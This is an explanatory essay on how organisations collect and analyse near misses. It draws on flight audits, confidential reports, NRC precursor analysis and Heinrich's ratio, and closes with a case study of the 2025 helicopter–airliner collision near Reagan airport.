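Observers record errors even when they have no consequences. They distinguish deliberate non-compliance from procedural slips, miscommunication, lack of knowledge or skill, and poor decisions where no rule applies. By 2013 the organisation that ran the audits had data from more than 20,000 flights at over 70 airlines. Nearly all the flights included an error, and 49% included at least one case of deliberate non-compliance. Common examples were leaving out altitude calls, doing checklists from memory and failing to make a required go-around.

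Crews that departed from procedures on purpose also made more mistakes:

| Deliberate departures on the flight | Average number of unintentional errors |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| One | 3.9 |
| Two or more | 7.5 |

The three groups of flights had about the same number of threats, so harder conditions probably do not explain the difference. But this does not show that breaking one rule causes other errors, because careless or poorly trained crews could be prone to both.

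One observer's account shows how two safeguards can conflict. A controller told the crew of a Boeing 777 to maintain 160 knots on the approach, presumably to maintain spacing between aircraft. The captain told the co-pilot to ignore the instruction so that the aircraft would be stable by 1,500 feet, and never informed the controller. Flight data would have recorded a stable approach, but only someone who heard the conversation could know that the crew had achieved it by disregarding an instruction.

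The figure of 49% could be too high, because observers have to infer intent from what crews do. They treat certain patterns as deliberate, such as leaving out the same call four or five times, but some of those crews may have forgotten. The figure could also be too low, because people tend to follow rules more closely when someone is watching. Some crews openly discussed breaking procedures in front of the observer, but others may have been more careful than usual.

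LOSA also reveals little about rare events such as resolution advisories. If the audited flights averaged two hours, all 20,000 together would have included only about six advisories.

Nuclear inspectors also look at ordinary work. In their industry, "operator workaround" includes extra steps that management knows about. Under an NRC inspection procedure, inspectors review the cumulative effect of a plant's workarounds on the reliability of its equipment and on the staff's ability to respond correctly and in time. This matters because an emergency may require several workarounds at once, as it did at Davis-Besse in 1985. Inspectors also check that the plant records significant workarounds and corrects the problems behind them. But a count of workarounds may miss some, because staff can get used to an awkward step and stop thinking of it as a problem.

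### Interviews

Interviewers can ask about events that nobody reported at the time. In 1947 the psychologists Fitts and Jones published an analysis of 460 errors that American military pilots had made with cockpit controls. They had asked pilots to describe in detail an error they had made or seen someone else make. In half of the cases, the pilot had confused one control with another, such as the levers for the flaps and the landing gear. The pattern suggested that the design was at fault, since the levers were often close together, felt alike and changed places from one aircraft to the next. Official records might have attributed these cases to pilot error.

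In 1954 the psychologist Flanagan, who had led the American military's wartime research on aircrew, set out a general method called the *critical incident technique*. The researcher first defines the aim of the activity, so that everyone agrees on what counts as helping or hindering it. People who did the work or watched it then describe specific occasions when somebody's action clearly made a difference. They explain what led up to it, exactly what the person did and what happened next. The researcher sorts the accounts into categories and stops collecting when new accounts add almost no new kinds of behaviour. Because the technique covers actions that helped as well as hindered, it can capture the unplanned recoveries that incident reports often leave out.

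The method's main weakness is that it relies on memory. In a comparison that Flanagan described, factory foremen who recorded incidents every day noted about twice as many as those who recorded them weekly, and about five times as many as those who waited two weeks. People also remember some events better than others. A pilot who raised the landing gear instead of the flaps will probably remember it for life, but may soon forget setting a dial slightly wrong. Interviews are therefore better for learning what kinds of error occur than how often they occur. For example, half of Fitts and Jones's cases involved confused controls, but the share among all errors may have been different.

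### What people leave out

Fear of punishment is the best-known reason for not reporting, and confidential systems exist largely to overcome it. But people also leave out events for reasons that confidentiality does not address. *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting* (van der Schaaf and Kanse, 2004) describes a Dutch chemical plant whose 200 employees submitted about two near-miss reports a day and did not expect punishment for doing so. Of the 50 reports the researchers examined, very few described the reporter's own errors.

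They then asked the operators on one of the plant's five shifts to keep confidential diaries for 15 working days and record every mistake they made and corrected. Twenty-one of the 24 took part and described 33 errors. The operators would have reported only three of these to the plant's usual system. If the other shifts were similar, and three shifts worked each day, operators were correcting six or seven of their own errors a day (33/15 × 3 = 6.6), about three times the daily number of reports of all kinds.

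None of the operators mentioned fear or shame as a reason for not reporting. They thought there was nothing to learn from the event, that the system was not meant for such things, or that a corrected mistake with no consequences did not need a report. Some managers and safety staff had expected fear or shame to be a major reason. Others had expected the operators to see the errors as minor, but the operators judged that the errors, if left uncorrected, could have been as serious as the events people normally reported. The study is small and covers only one plant. That plant is unusually open, which makes the result more worrying, because even more near misses probably go unreported at plants where people fear punishment.

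The choice of events can also distort what a record shows about causes. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* describes how the researcher Wright compared near misses with unsafe acts, using confidential reports from Scottish railways. Near misses included a train overshooting a platform, and unsafe acts included a driver testing the brakes in a way that could not show how well they would work at normal speed. Technical faults made up 21% of the causes of near misses but only 1% of the causes of unsafe acts, while organisational and managerial problems made up 30% and 54% respectively. A railway that collected only near misses would therefore have paid more attention to technical faults and less to organisation and management.

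Relationships at work also affect reporting. In *Risky Information*, Mascini (1998) analysed 208 reports by employees of an industrial company and found that how they reported an event varied with how socially and hierarchically close they were to the person held responsible. An earlier survey that van der Schaaf and Kanse cite gave British train drivers a list of possible reasons for not reporting an incident, including wanting to keep someone else out of trouble and preferring to tell a colleague directly.

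The most serious gap in incident reports may be practices that have become normal. ICAO argues in its manual that people will not report their group's accepted shortcuts because they no longer see them as unusual. Before the mechanic stepped in, the packing plant crew would have had no reason to report the quick reset. Confidentiality would not have helped, since they didn't feel they had anything to hide.

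### More danger or more trust

The number of reports depends on how many events happen and what share of them people report. Suppose that an airline had 1,000 near misses last year and its staff reported 10% of them. This year it receives 50% more reports. At least three explanations fit:

| | Near misses | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| This year, if danger has grown | 1,500 | 10% | 150 |
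| This year, if trust has grown | 1,000 | 15% | 150 |
| This year, if trust has grown and danger has fallen | 750 | 20% | 150 |

The airline sees only the last column, so it cannot tell whether near misses have risen by half, stayed the same or fallen by a quarter. The amount of flying may also have changed. If the airline made twice as many flights this year, even 1,500 near misses would mean a 25% lower rate per flight.

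ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. More flying is the most obvious explanation for the 62% rise between 2020 and 2023, because airlines flew far less in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The 2023 total was nearly 2% lower than in 2019. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'* reports that NASA read the 2023 surge as a sign that aviation professionals were taking an active part in safety, but the counts alone are not evidence of a change in culture.

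People tend to worry when the number of reports falls. The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) expresses concern that voluntary reports from US military airlift crews were on course to fall from 688 in fiscal year 2024 to 543 in 2025, a drop of 21%. That concern may be justified, but anyone who always welcomes a rise and worries about a fall is treating the count purely as a measure of trust, and could miss a real increase in danger.

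The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which collects similar reports from private and charter flights, was more cautious. Its monthly total of reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) lists better safety, the end of winter weather and holiday traffic, and lower participation as possible reasons. The 2026 review concludes that the reports can show where risk is concentrated but not how much it has changed. That seems the right way to use voluntary reports in general, although the apparent concentration may partly reflect which events people are most willing to report.

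### Checking one method against another

When reports of near misses increase, a second method of collection can help to show whether near misses have become more common or people have become more willing to report them. Suppose that an airline makes 100,000 approaches a year and its flight data show 3,500 unstable ones, of which pilots report 70. The next year they report 140. If the flight data still show 3,500, the share reported has risen from 2% to 4%, so pilots have become more willing to report. If the data show 7,000, the share is still 2% and unstable approaches have doubled.

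Estimates of how often approaches are unstable agree fairly well. LOSA observers recorded unstable approaches on 4% of flights, and ALG JSAIT, a joint team from American industry and government, found that 3% of approaches in US airspace were unstable. The definitions may differ slightly, but the agreement makes it unlikely that either figure is badly wrong. The team also combined flight data with weather records and controllers' reports to see the conditions around each go-around and sometimes what the crew and controller had said to each other.

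Agreement between two methods is less reassuring when they share a weakness. A survey of pilots and a set of their confidential reports will both miss errors that the pilots never noticed, even if the two sources match closely. The diaries at the Dutch plant were a useful check because operators were asked to record in them the events they left out of the usual reports.

Confidentiality limits such checks. Once NASA has removed the names and other identifying details from a report, an airline can compare totals but cannot reliably match the pilot's explanation to the recorded data from the same flight. A trusted intermediary could match the two before removing the names, but pilots would then have to trust one more organisation with their identities.

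Simple equipment can also provide a check. At the packing plant, a log of the light beam and the reset button might show that the crew usually restarted the arm four seconds after it stopped, too soon for anyone to have walked to the entrance and looked inside. Managers could learn about the habit without relying on anyone to report it, but they would still have to ask the crew why they did it to find out about the dust.

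## From one event to an estimate of risk

Once a near miss is on record, an analyst has to judge how close it came to an accident. One event that harmed nobody may have come far closer than another.

### Taking one event apart

At the packing plant, the analyst would begin by putting the events in order, from the jammed box to the colleague's shout. The next step is to list everything that could have protected the mechanic and note how it performed. Suppose that the cell also had an emergency stop cord on its back wall:

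| Protection | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Light beam and power cut | Stopped the arm when the mechanic entered | Held |
| Rule about checking the cell | The crew member did not look | Failed |
| Emergency stop cord | Nobody pulled it | Never tested |
| Colleague's shout | Stopped the reset | Held, but nobody had planned it |

The cord did not fail, but nobody knows whether the mechanic could have reached it in time, so the analyst should not assume it would have prevented an injury.

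The analyst then asks what would have had to be different for the mechanic to get hurt. Here, the colleague would only have had to walk past a minute later. If the arm always restarted very slowly, the mechanic would also have had to miss seeing it move, so the event would have been further from an accident.

The reason a safeguard failed also matters. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) describes an employee who died after entering an enclosed area without doing the required test for toxic gas. The gas alarms had been deteriorating for years. Managers had rejected an auditor's advice to replace them and had cut the maintenance staff by a third, and supervisors had let people skip the test. An investigation that stopped at the employee's mistake would have left the alarms broken. Manuele, a safety consultant, had examined more than 1,700 investigation reports and judged the information on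 causes inadequate in about 80% of them.

This kind of analysis gives an organisation a list of things to fix, but it is a poor way to rank near misses. The American nuclear regulator ranks them by probability.

### Precursor analysis at nuclear plants

In 1978 a committee that had reviewed a major study of reactor risk recommended applying the study's methods to events at real plants. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor Program to do this. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method.

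When something disturbs a plant, such as a reactor trip or a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the *conditional core damage probability*. This is the probability of core damage given the disturbance and the equipment that was unavailable. The NRC's computer model of each plant contains the combinations of failures that could damage the core. Analysts set the probability of whatever went wrong to 1, because it happened. Safeguards that worked keep their normal chance of failing, since one success does not prove they would always work. The model then combines the probabilities of all the remaining paths to core damage.

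Sometimes equipment is out of order but nothing else goes wrong. Analysts then calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted:

increase = (yearly risk with the fault − normal yearly risk) × years the fault lasted

Suppose a plant's normal risk of core damage is 1 in 100,000 a year, and it rises to 4 in 100,000 a year when an emergency generator cannot run. If the fault lasts 93 days, the added risk is 3/100,000 × 93/365, or about 7.6 in a million. If a test reveals the fault after 10 days, the added risk is about 0.8 in a million.

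The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* counts an event as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, an important precursor at one in 10,000, and a significant precursor at one in 1,000. Some plants have a higher threshold for disturbances, equal to their risk from a permanent loss of feedwater or of the condenser that normally removes the reactor's heat. In March 2024, for example, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana tripped the reactor and cut off some of its outside power. The NRC put the probability of core damage at 6 in a million, which was below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so the event did not count as a precursor.

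The analysts first estimate the risk as if the crew did nothing about the failed equipment. They then consider whether the crew could have repaired it or done its job another way. They also look for faults that overlapped. If two pumps were each out of order for three months and those periods overlapped by six weeks, the plant had neither pump for six weeks. The analysts can miss some overlaps because plants don't have to report a fault if a backup was working.

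American nuclear plants issued 165 event reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Screening removed 141, and nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. The NRC found a tenth through an inspection. Six of the ten were emergency diesel generator faults that had lasted 93 to 274 days.

The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. The number of precursors showed no significant upward trend, which the NRC takes as evidence that the companies' risk management and its own oversight are working. That is reasonable evidence about the number of precursors but much weaker evidence about the total risk, because ten years is too short to tell whether the risk is rising when two events account for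 most of it.

The NRC's list of significant precursors goes back to the early 1970s and includes several events at plants already familiar from the nuclear cases:

| Event | Estimated probability of core damage |
|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, 1975: an engineer checking for air leaks with a candle starts a fire that damages control cables | 0.4 |
| Rancho Seco, 1978: faulty instruments hide a lack of water in the steam generators, which boil dry | 0.3 |
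| Davis-Besse, 1985: all feedwater fails | 0.01 |
| Davis-Besse, 2002: inspections find damage to the reactor vessel's lid and other faults | 0.006 |
| Salem, 1983: the automatic shutdown fails | 0.005 |
| Davis-Besse, 1977: the relief valve sticks open | 0.001 |

If the figures for Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco are right, there was a 58% chance that at least one of the two events would damage a core (1 − 0.6 × 0.7), but neither did.

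The 1977 event at Davis-Besse only just qualifies as significant by its estimated risk, yet a similar sequence destroyed much of the core at Three Mile Island 18 months later. The estimate covers one event at one plant, so it does not measure how many crews elsewhere had learned to respond to the pressuriser in the same way, which was the more important lesson.

### A worked example

The plant and numbers in this example are invented. The plant has two backup feedwater trains, each with its own pump, pipes and valves. If both fail, the operators can still cool the core with a last-resort method like feed and bleed.

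| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The plant loses its normal feedwater | 1 (it happened) |
| One backup train is already out for repair | 1 (it was) |
| The other backup train fails | 0.02 |
| The operators fail to start last-resort cooling in time | 0.01 |

The conditional core damage probability is

1 × 1 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

This makes the event an important precursor but not a significant one.

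Now suppose that records from similar plants show that crews hesitate to start last-resort cooling, as the crew at Davis-Besse did in 1985, and that the true probability of failing to start it in time is 0.3. The result becomes

1 × 1 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006, or about 1 in 170

This is thirty times as high and well above the threshold for a significant precursor, although the equipment is the same. The event would cross the threshold at any human-error probability of 0.05 or more.

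These figures treat the failures of the two trains as independent. If the same poor maintenance had affected both, as it did Salem's two breakers, the second train might fail with probability 0.1 instead of 0.02, and the result would be 0.03.

The example also leaves out the chance that the crew restores the feedwater. If crews restored it in time in nine cases out of ten, whether or not they hesitated, the result would fall from 0.006 to 0.0006, below the threshold again. But crews may hesitate because they expect a repair to succeed. Waiting is less dangerous if they wait only when the repair is close, and more dangerous if they are too optimistic, so an analyst needs to know why crews hesitate as well as how often.

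### Where human-error probabilities come from

The best way to estimate how often operators fail at a task would be to divide the number of failures by the number of attempts. This is often possible for pumps, because plants test them regularly. But operators almost never have to use last-resort cooling, so there are too few attempts to estimate a failure rate this way.

Analysts instead start with a standard probability of failure and adjust it for the conditions. SPAR-H, a method developed for the NRC, starts at 0.01 for failing to work out what is wrong and 0.001 for failing to carry out an action. The analyst then multiplies by factors for the time available, stress, training, the quality of the procedures and displays, and other conditions. Poor displays multiply the probability by 10, and missing or misleading ones by 50. For working out what is wrong, the display factor alone therefore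 raises the probability to 0.1 or 0.5. At Davis-Besse in 1985, the control room had no working display of one of the trends the emergency procedure relied on, and analysts could reasonably disagree about which factor applied.

Simulators provide some evidence, but usually not enough to confirm a small probability of failure. If 20 crews all succeed at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, since even at that rate there is a 5% chance that all 20 will succeed. It would take about 300 successes in a row to support an upper limit of 1% with the same confidence. Researchers have also asked analysts to predict how crews would perform in a Norwegian simulator, and the predictions for the same task varied widely between methods.

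A simulator may also fail to reproduce the reason crews hesitate, because starting feed and bleed in an exercise does not contaminate a real building or close a real plant for days. Reports and interviews after real events are therefore valuable even when there are few of them. If 3 of 10 crews in comparable emergencies waited too long, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but any rate in that range would put the event in the worked example above the threshold for a significant precursor.

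### Heinrich's ratio

Most organisations don't have a model of every path to an accident, and many have relied on the simpler idea that reducing minor events will also reduce serious ones. This idea goes back to *Industrial Accident Prevention*, a 1931 book by H. W. Heinrich, who had worked mainly in the insurance industry. Heinrich estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety specialists often draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

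The evidence for the ratio is poor. Manuele tried to find Heinrich's original data and could not. In the first edition of the book, the 330 accidents were described as having the same cause. In the second they were described as similar, and in the third as of the same kind and involving the same person, with no explanation for the changes. The fourth edition, published 28 years after the first, added that the figures came from more than 5,000 cases. If the ratio held, more than 4,500 of those cases would have been accidents without injuries, which companies rarely recorded.

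People also misread the ratio. Heinrich used "major injury" to mean any case reported to an insurer or the state compensation authorities, which covered almost anything that needed more than first aid. The ratio therefore does not measure the risk of death. It also cannot apply to every kind of accident. Manuele points out that a construction worker who falls from the tenth floor does not have a 10 in 11 chance of escaping injury.

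More recent figures show that minor and serious injuries do not fall at the same rate. Manuele cites inflation-adjusted data on American workers' compensation claims for 1999 and 2003. Between those years, the percentage fall in claims worth $10,000 to $50,000 was about a third of the fall in claims under $2,000, and for claims above $50,000 it was about a fifth.

The 1980 edition of Heinrich's book, revised by two other authors, reported that the frequency of injuries in the United States had dropped by 80% over 40 years, while the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities had dropped by 67%. The book used these figures to argue against the shared-cause idea. Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, thinks similar figures in the same passage suggest that frequency and severity are related. The worst cases became much rarer, even though their share of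 all injuries rose by about 65% (0.33/0.20 = 1.65). The figures cannot show whether preventing minor injuries helped, since better machinery or a shift to safer jobs could have reduced both minor and severe injuries.

### Do near misses and accidents share causes?

Wright argues that people on both sides of this debate have confused the claim that minor and serious events occur in a fixed ratio with the claim that they have the same causes, known as the *common cause hypothesis*. At a level crossing, for example, a collision may happen because a driver tries to beat the train or because the warning lights fail. Its severity depends on other things, such as the train's speed and the number of passengers. Collisions and near misses could therefore have the same causes even if their ratio varied greatly between crossings.

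To test the hypothesis, Wright studied 240 incidents at one British railway company. Seventeen had caused injury or death, 25 had caused damage and 198 were near misses. Wright assigned 750 causes to these incidents, using 21 categories, and compared each category's share of the causes across levels of severity.

Only three of the 21 categories differed significantly. Problems with procedures made up 16.6% of the causes of incidents with injury or death but 6.9% of the causes of near misses. The figures were 7.7% and 0.7% for training, and 10.2% and 2.3% for "knowledge-based errors", which people make when they have to reason through an unfamiliar situation. Wright concluded that the results gave the hypothesis "qualified support".

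Even that may be generous, because a study with only 17 cases of injury or death can easily miss real differences. Wright also compared four broad groups of causes and found no significant difference in any of them, but only after tightening the significance threshold from the usual 5% to 1.25% to allow for four comparisons. At 5%, two of the four groups would have differed significantly. A stricter threshold is a sensible precaution when researchers hope to find a difference, but Wright's hypothesis was that there was none, so the stricter threshold made it easier to support.

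However, some of the differences may come from how the events were investigated. Formal inquiries examined the most serious incidents in depth, while drivers reported many of the near misses confidentially. Wright suggests that managers, who ran the inquiries, were more likely to look for faults in training and procedures. Drivers may also have been unaware of some of their own knowledge-based errors.

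Wright and van der Schaaf also compared causes at one British railway company in *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* (2005). A study of Dutch railways, *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007), considered only trains that had passed a signal at danger. It found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses.

Comparing events of one kind tests the hypothesis more fairly. A driver can miss a red signal for the same reason in two places, but in one there is another train ahead, and in the other the track layout makes a collision impossible. The hypothesis is much less plausible for a collection of unrelated events.

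### When counting minor events helps

Counting the wrong minor events can mislead managers of chemical plants about the risk of a major accident. Wright describes a 1993 analysis that found little or no correlation between injuries that kept people off work and releases of hazardous materials. At one Dutch plant, the safety researcher Andrew Hale found that almost all such injuries happened during activities like walking around the site or using the stairs. Better handrails would prevent some of these injuries but would not prevent an explosion. Managers who judged a plant's safety by its injury count could believe it was getting safer each year while its pressure valves deteriorated.

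Hale therefore proposed a separate triangle for each type of accident, containing only the minor events that could have developed into it. A small leak of flammable gas belongs in the triangle for explosions, but a sprained ankle does not. This seems the most useful version of Heinrich's idea. Counting minor events can then reveal a problem early, if they are frequent enough for a change to be noticeable.

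It is hard to decide which events could have become serious. In the railway reporting system that Wright helped to develop, people rated the potential consequences of the incidents they reported, and they rated a third as potentially fatal. Wright suggests that some people exaggerated to be taken seriously, while others imagined every possible failure happening at once. The system's administrators tried rating the incidents themselves, but their ratings proved unreliable. The NRC's method is more disciplined because it accounts for how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail, but few organisations have the models or staff to use it.

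### Why rates need exposure

Even a count of the right events can mislead without the exposure. Suppose that one level crossing has 12 near misses a year and another has 4. Vehicles and trains arrive at about the same time on 60,000 occasions a year at the busier crossing and on 4,000 at the quieter one:

| Crossing | Near misses | Occasions | Near misses per 10,000 occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busier | 12 | 60,000 | 2 |
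| Quieter | 4 | 4,000 | 10 |

The quieter crossing is five times as dangerous each time it is used, so an engineer looking for a badly designed crossing should start there. But the busier one has three times as many near misses, so halving the risk there would prevent more of them. Both the rate and the count leave out near misses that nobody reported.

The choice of exposure also matters. Dividing by the number of trains would be easier, because railways already count them, but that rate can rise even when drivers are just as careful as before. If both rail and road traffic doubled, vehicles and trains would arrive together about four times as often, so the number of near misses per train would double.

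## Why recorded near misses are often not acted on

An organisation can record a near miss, estimate its risk correctly and still change nothing. One reason is that people tend to treat a good outcome as proof that they were safe. Another is that the people who notice a danger often cannot remove it, and those who can may never have to decide whether to do so.

### How a good outcome hides a risk

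In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure. Since only luck had separated the near miss from a failure, participants were largely judging the outcome.

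In further experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. In one, everyone saw the same failure data, but Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. People who knew about near misses took more risk. They felt safer, though they did not necessarily think failure was less probable. Telling staff the correct probability may therefore not be enough to make them careful.

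A good outcome is usually only weak evidence of safety. Suppose a safeguard is equally likely to be good, failing in 2% of uses, or poor, failing in 20%, so its expected failure rate is 11%. A second safeguard behind it works nine times out of ten. If an analyst learns only that nobody got hurt on one occasion, the estimate for the first safeguard should fall from 11% to 10.9%. If the analyst also learns that the first safeguard failed and the second held, the estimate should rise to 18% (10/11 × 20% + 1/11 × 2%), because a poor safeguard is ten times as likely to fail as a good one.

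A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about a cruise, a household facing a hurricane, and an oil rig threatened by a storm. They counted a good outcome as a near miss only if it depended on chance, which excludes last-minute rescues. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took it as evidence of resilience and accepted more risk the next time, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took it as evidence of vulnerability and took more precautions.

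The packing plant could truthfully record that "a colleague stopped the reset and nobody was hurt". It could also record that the crew was about to restart the arm with a mechanic within its reach, and that the colleague was there by chance. The second version is more likely to lead the plant to move the button. But if managers described every minor event as a near disaster, staff would soon treat them as false alarms.

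People do not always become complacent after a lucky escape. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which missed the state. Hurricane Fran threatened it later that year. Dow and Cutter (1998), whose study PreventionWeb summarises, found that the unnecessary evacuations for Bertha played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran.

### Which near misses airlines learn from

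*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found that American airlines became safer after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses with obvious signs of danger, but not after near misses that looked harmless. Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) gives fires on board and ice on the wings as examples of near misses with obvious signs of danger, and an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should be stationary as an example of one that looks harmless.

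Airlines can reasonably deal first with events that have led to accidents before, because those accidents are evidence of danger, but this approach misses sequences of events that could cause an accident and have not yet done so. Madsen thought that airlines already paid more attention to near misses than any other industry, and suggested that they re-examine events once considered unacceptable that had become common. The helicopters that regularly passed close to airliners near Washington seem to be an example.

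### The collision near Reagan airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died.

The helicopter was flying along Route 4, a charted path that followed the river's east bank. The PSA Airlines jet was about to land on runway 33, and its approach crossed the route. Helicopters were supposed to stay at or below 200 feet there, but the two aircraft collided at 278 feet. Even at 200 feet, a helicopter over the bank would have been only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach, and closer if it flew further out over the water.

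The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the collision, found that the danger had been apparent in several sets of data. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) includes these records of helicopters and airliners near the airport:

| Record | Who had access | Period | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar tracks | FAA, ASIAS | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 passes within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically; 85 of them within 1,500 feet and 200 feet |
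| TCAS alerts recorded on airliners | Airlines, ASIAS | 2021 to 2024 | 5,328 traffic advisories and 78 resolution advisories caused by helicopters |
| Pilots' voluntary reports to airlines | Airlines, ASIAS | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 close calls among 16,116 reports |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | FAA, ASIAS | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 close calls among 172,518 reports |
| Confidential reports to NASA | Public | 1988 to 2024 | 33 close calls |
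| Army near-miss reports | Army | October 2019 to February 2025 | 24 reports, none near the airport |

ASIAS is an FAA-supported programme in which airlines and other organisations pool their safety data. Its analysts counted the radar passes for the NTSB after the collision. The larger count overstates the danger, because the data do not show when a pilot had the other aircraft in sight and was deliberately keeping clear of it. That is a weaker reason to discount the 85 closest passes.

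None of those 85 passes ended in a collision. That record could easily have seemed reassuring, although it did not rule out a 3.5% chance of collision on each pass. With that risk, there would still have been about a 5% chance of getting through all 85 without a collision (0.965^85 ≈ 0.05). At 2.2 such passes a month, there would be a collision about every 13 months on average.

### Why the data did not change the route

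The FAA had no standard definition of a close pass and did not routinely count the close passes in its radar data. Other organisations relied on measures that missed the danger. PSA required its pilots to report resolution advisories, but TCAS does not issue them below 900 feet, and the aircraft in danger were about to land. TCAS gives traffic advisories at lower heights, but about half the airliners using the airport did not record them for later analysis.

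By one measure, the airport even looked safer than average, with 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 nearby flights between February 2020 and February 2025, compared with 21.7 nationwide. ASIAS had found some risk near two bridges, but resolution advisories could not reveal the risk closer to the runway. PSA, the pilots' union and the controllers' union all told investigators they had not identified an increased risk of collision with helicopters there. The controllers' union had agreements to share reports with 35 airlines but none with the military, which flew 79% of the helicopter flights on the routes near the airport.

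The Army collected flight data from its Black Hawks only for maintenance, so it did not know how its crews were flying. Defence policy required it to monitor this, but nobody had funded the programme. In 13 months of FAA data, 260 of 523 helicopter flights through the northern part of Route 4 exceeded the height limit at least once. Most of the Army pilots whom investigators interviewed wrongly believed that staying within the limit would keep them clear of airliners. The Army had also not made sure that pilots understood the permitted errors in their altimeters, so a crew could fly too high without realising it.

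Better data sharing would have helped, but the FAA already had radar tracks and controllers' reports, and it had the power to change the route. Controllers had repeatedly raised concerns. The NTSB found that the FAA had not carried out the regular route reviews its own rules required and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. In 2022 the FAA introduced a process for tracing the causes of risky encounters, but it withdrew the process for revision after three months and had not introduced it nationwide when the NTSB published its report.

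Meanwhile, controllers gradually came to rely on visual separation as the main way of keeping helicopters and airliners apart, because it kept traffic moving and nearly always worked. Under visual separation, a pilot reports seeing another aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. On the night of the collision, the helicopter's instructor pilot twice reported having the jet in sight and asked for visual separation. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet, whose lights were among several sets visible in the dark.

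### Position broadcasting in practice

Many aircraft broadcast their position using ADS-B Out, part of a system called Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast. ADS-B In receives these broadcasts from other aircraft and can show their positions to the crew. If two aircraft both have working ADS-B Out and ADS-B In, each crew can see the other aircraft on a display even when it is too dark to find it by eye.

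Neither crew had this protection in practice. Military procedures and an FAA exemption allowed the helicopter to fly without broadcasting. Its transponder was on anyway, but it didn't send the helicopter's position because its settings had been wrong since the Army installed the equipment. Correct settings would not have helped the jet's crew, who had no ADS-B In, or given the controller better information.

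The helicopter crew carried tablets that could display ADS-B traffic, including the jet, and could have warned them 48 seconds before the collision, roughly as much time as the crews at Yaizu and Überlingen had after their first TCAS alert. But Army pilots did not usually watch the tablets while flying low on these routes. Their helmets could not receive the audible warning, and the cabin was too noisy for them to hear it otherwise. The tablets therefore did not work as a traffic warning system, although a list of the equipment on board would have suggested that the crew had one.

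The jet's TCAS gave a traffic advisory, but it could not issue an instruction to climb or descend because the jet was too low. In NTSB simulations, a newer system that could issue such instructions at lower heights reduced the risk of collision by more than 90%. The NTSB had recommended ADS-B In before the accident, but the FAA had not required it.

### What has changed since

On 14 March 2025, 44 days after the collision, the FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts. It also stopped using runway 33 and certain other runways during the limited helicopter operations it still allowed nearby. Flying's *FAA Bars ‘Nonessential’ Helicopters at Reagan Airport, Deploys AI for More Analysis* reports that the ban on nonessential helicopter flights is permanent. The changes do not appear technically difficult, so the FAA could probably have made them years earlier.

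In October 2025 the FAA updated the helicopter routes at Reagan and two nearby airports, according to its *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair*. Controllers also began using a new system to schedule departures. The National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, appointed a committee to study the capital's airspace design, civil and military coordination, and operational safety, according to the project page.

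The wider problems will take longer to fix. In January 2026 the NTSB made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* puts the use of ADS-B In at the top of the list. The U.S. House of Representatives has passed a bill with sections on notifying organisations of close passes, analysing the data and reviewing helicopter charts every year. Moving a route removes one hazard, whereas these measures would address how organisations learn from near misses.

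AVweb's *NTSB Warns Congress Over DCA Airspace Provision* reports that in December 2025 Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, objected to a clause in a defence bill that would have allowed military helicopter training under conditions similar to those before the collision. She said the clause relied on TCAS alerts, which do not work fully at low altitude. For the same reason, the records of resolution advisories had not shown the danger.

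### Does reporting reduce accidents?

The airline study offers some of the best evidence that organisations can become safer by learning from near misses. But it examined what airlines did after certain near misses, and does not show that starting a reporting system or getting more reports prevents accidents. Woodier also found little evidence that either does.

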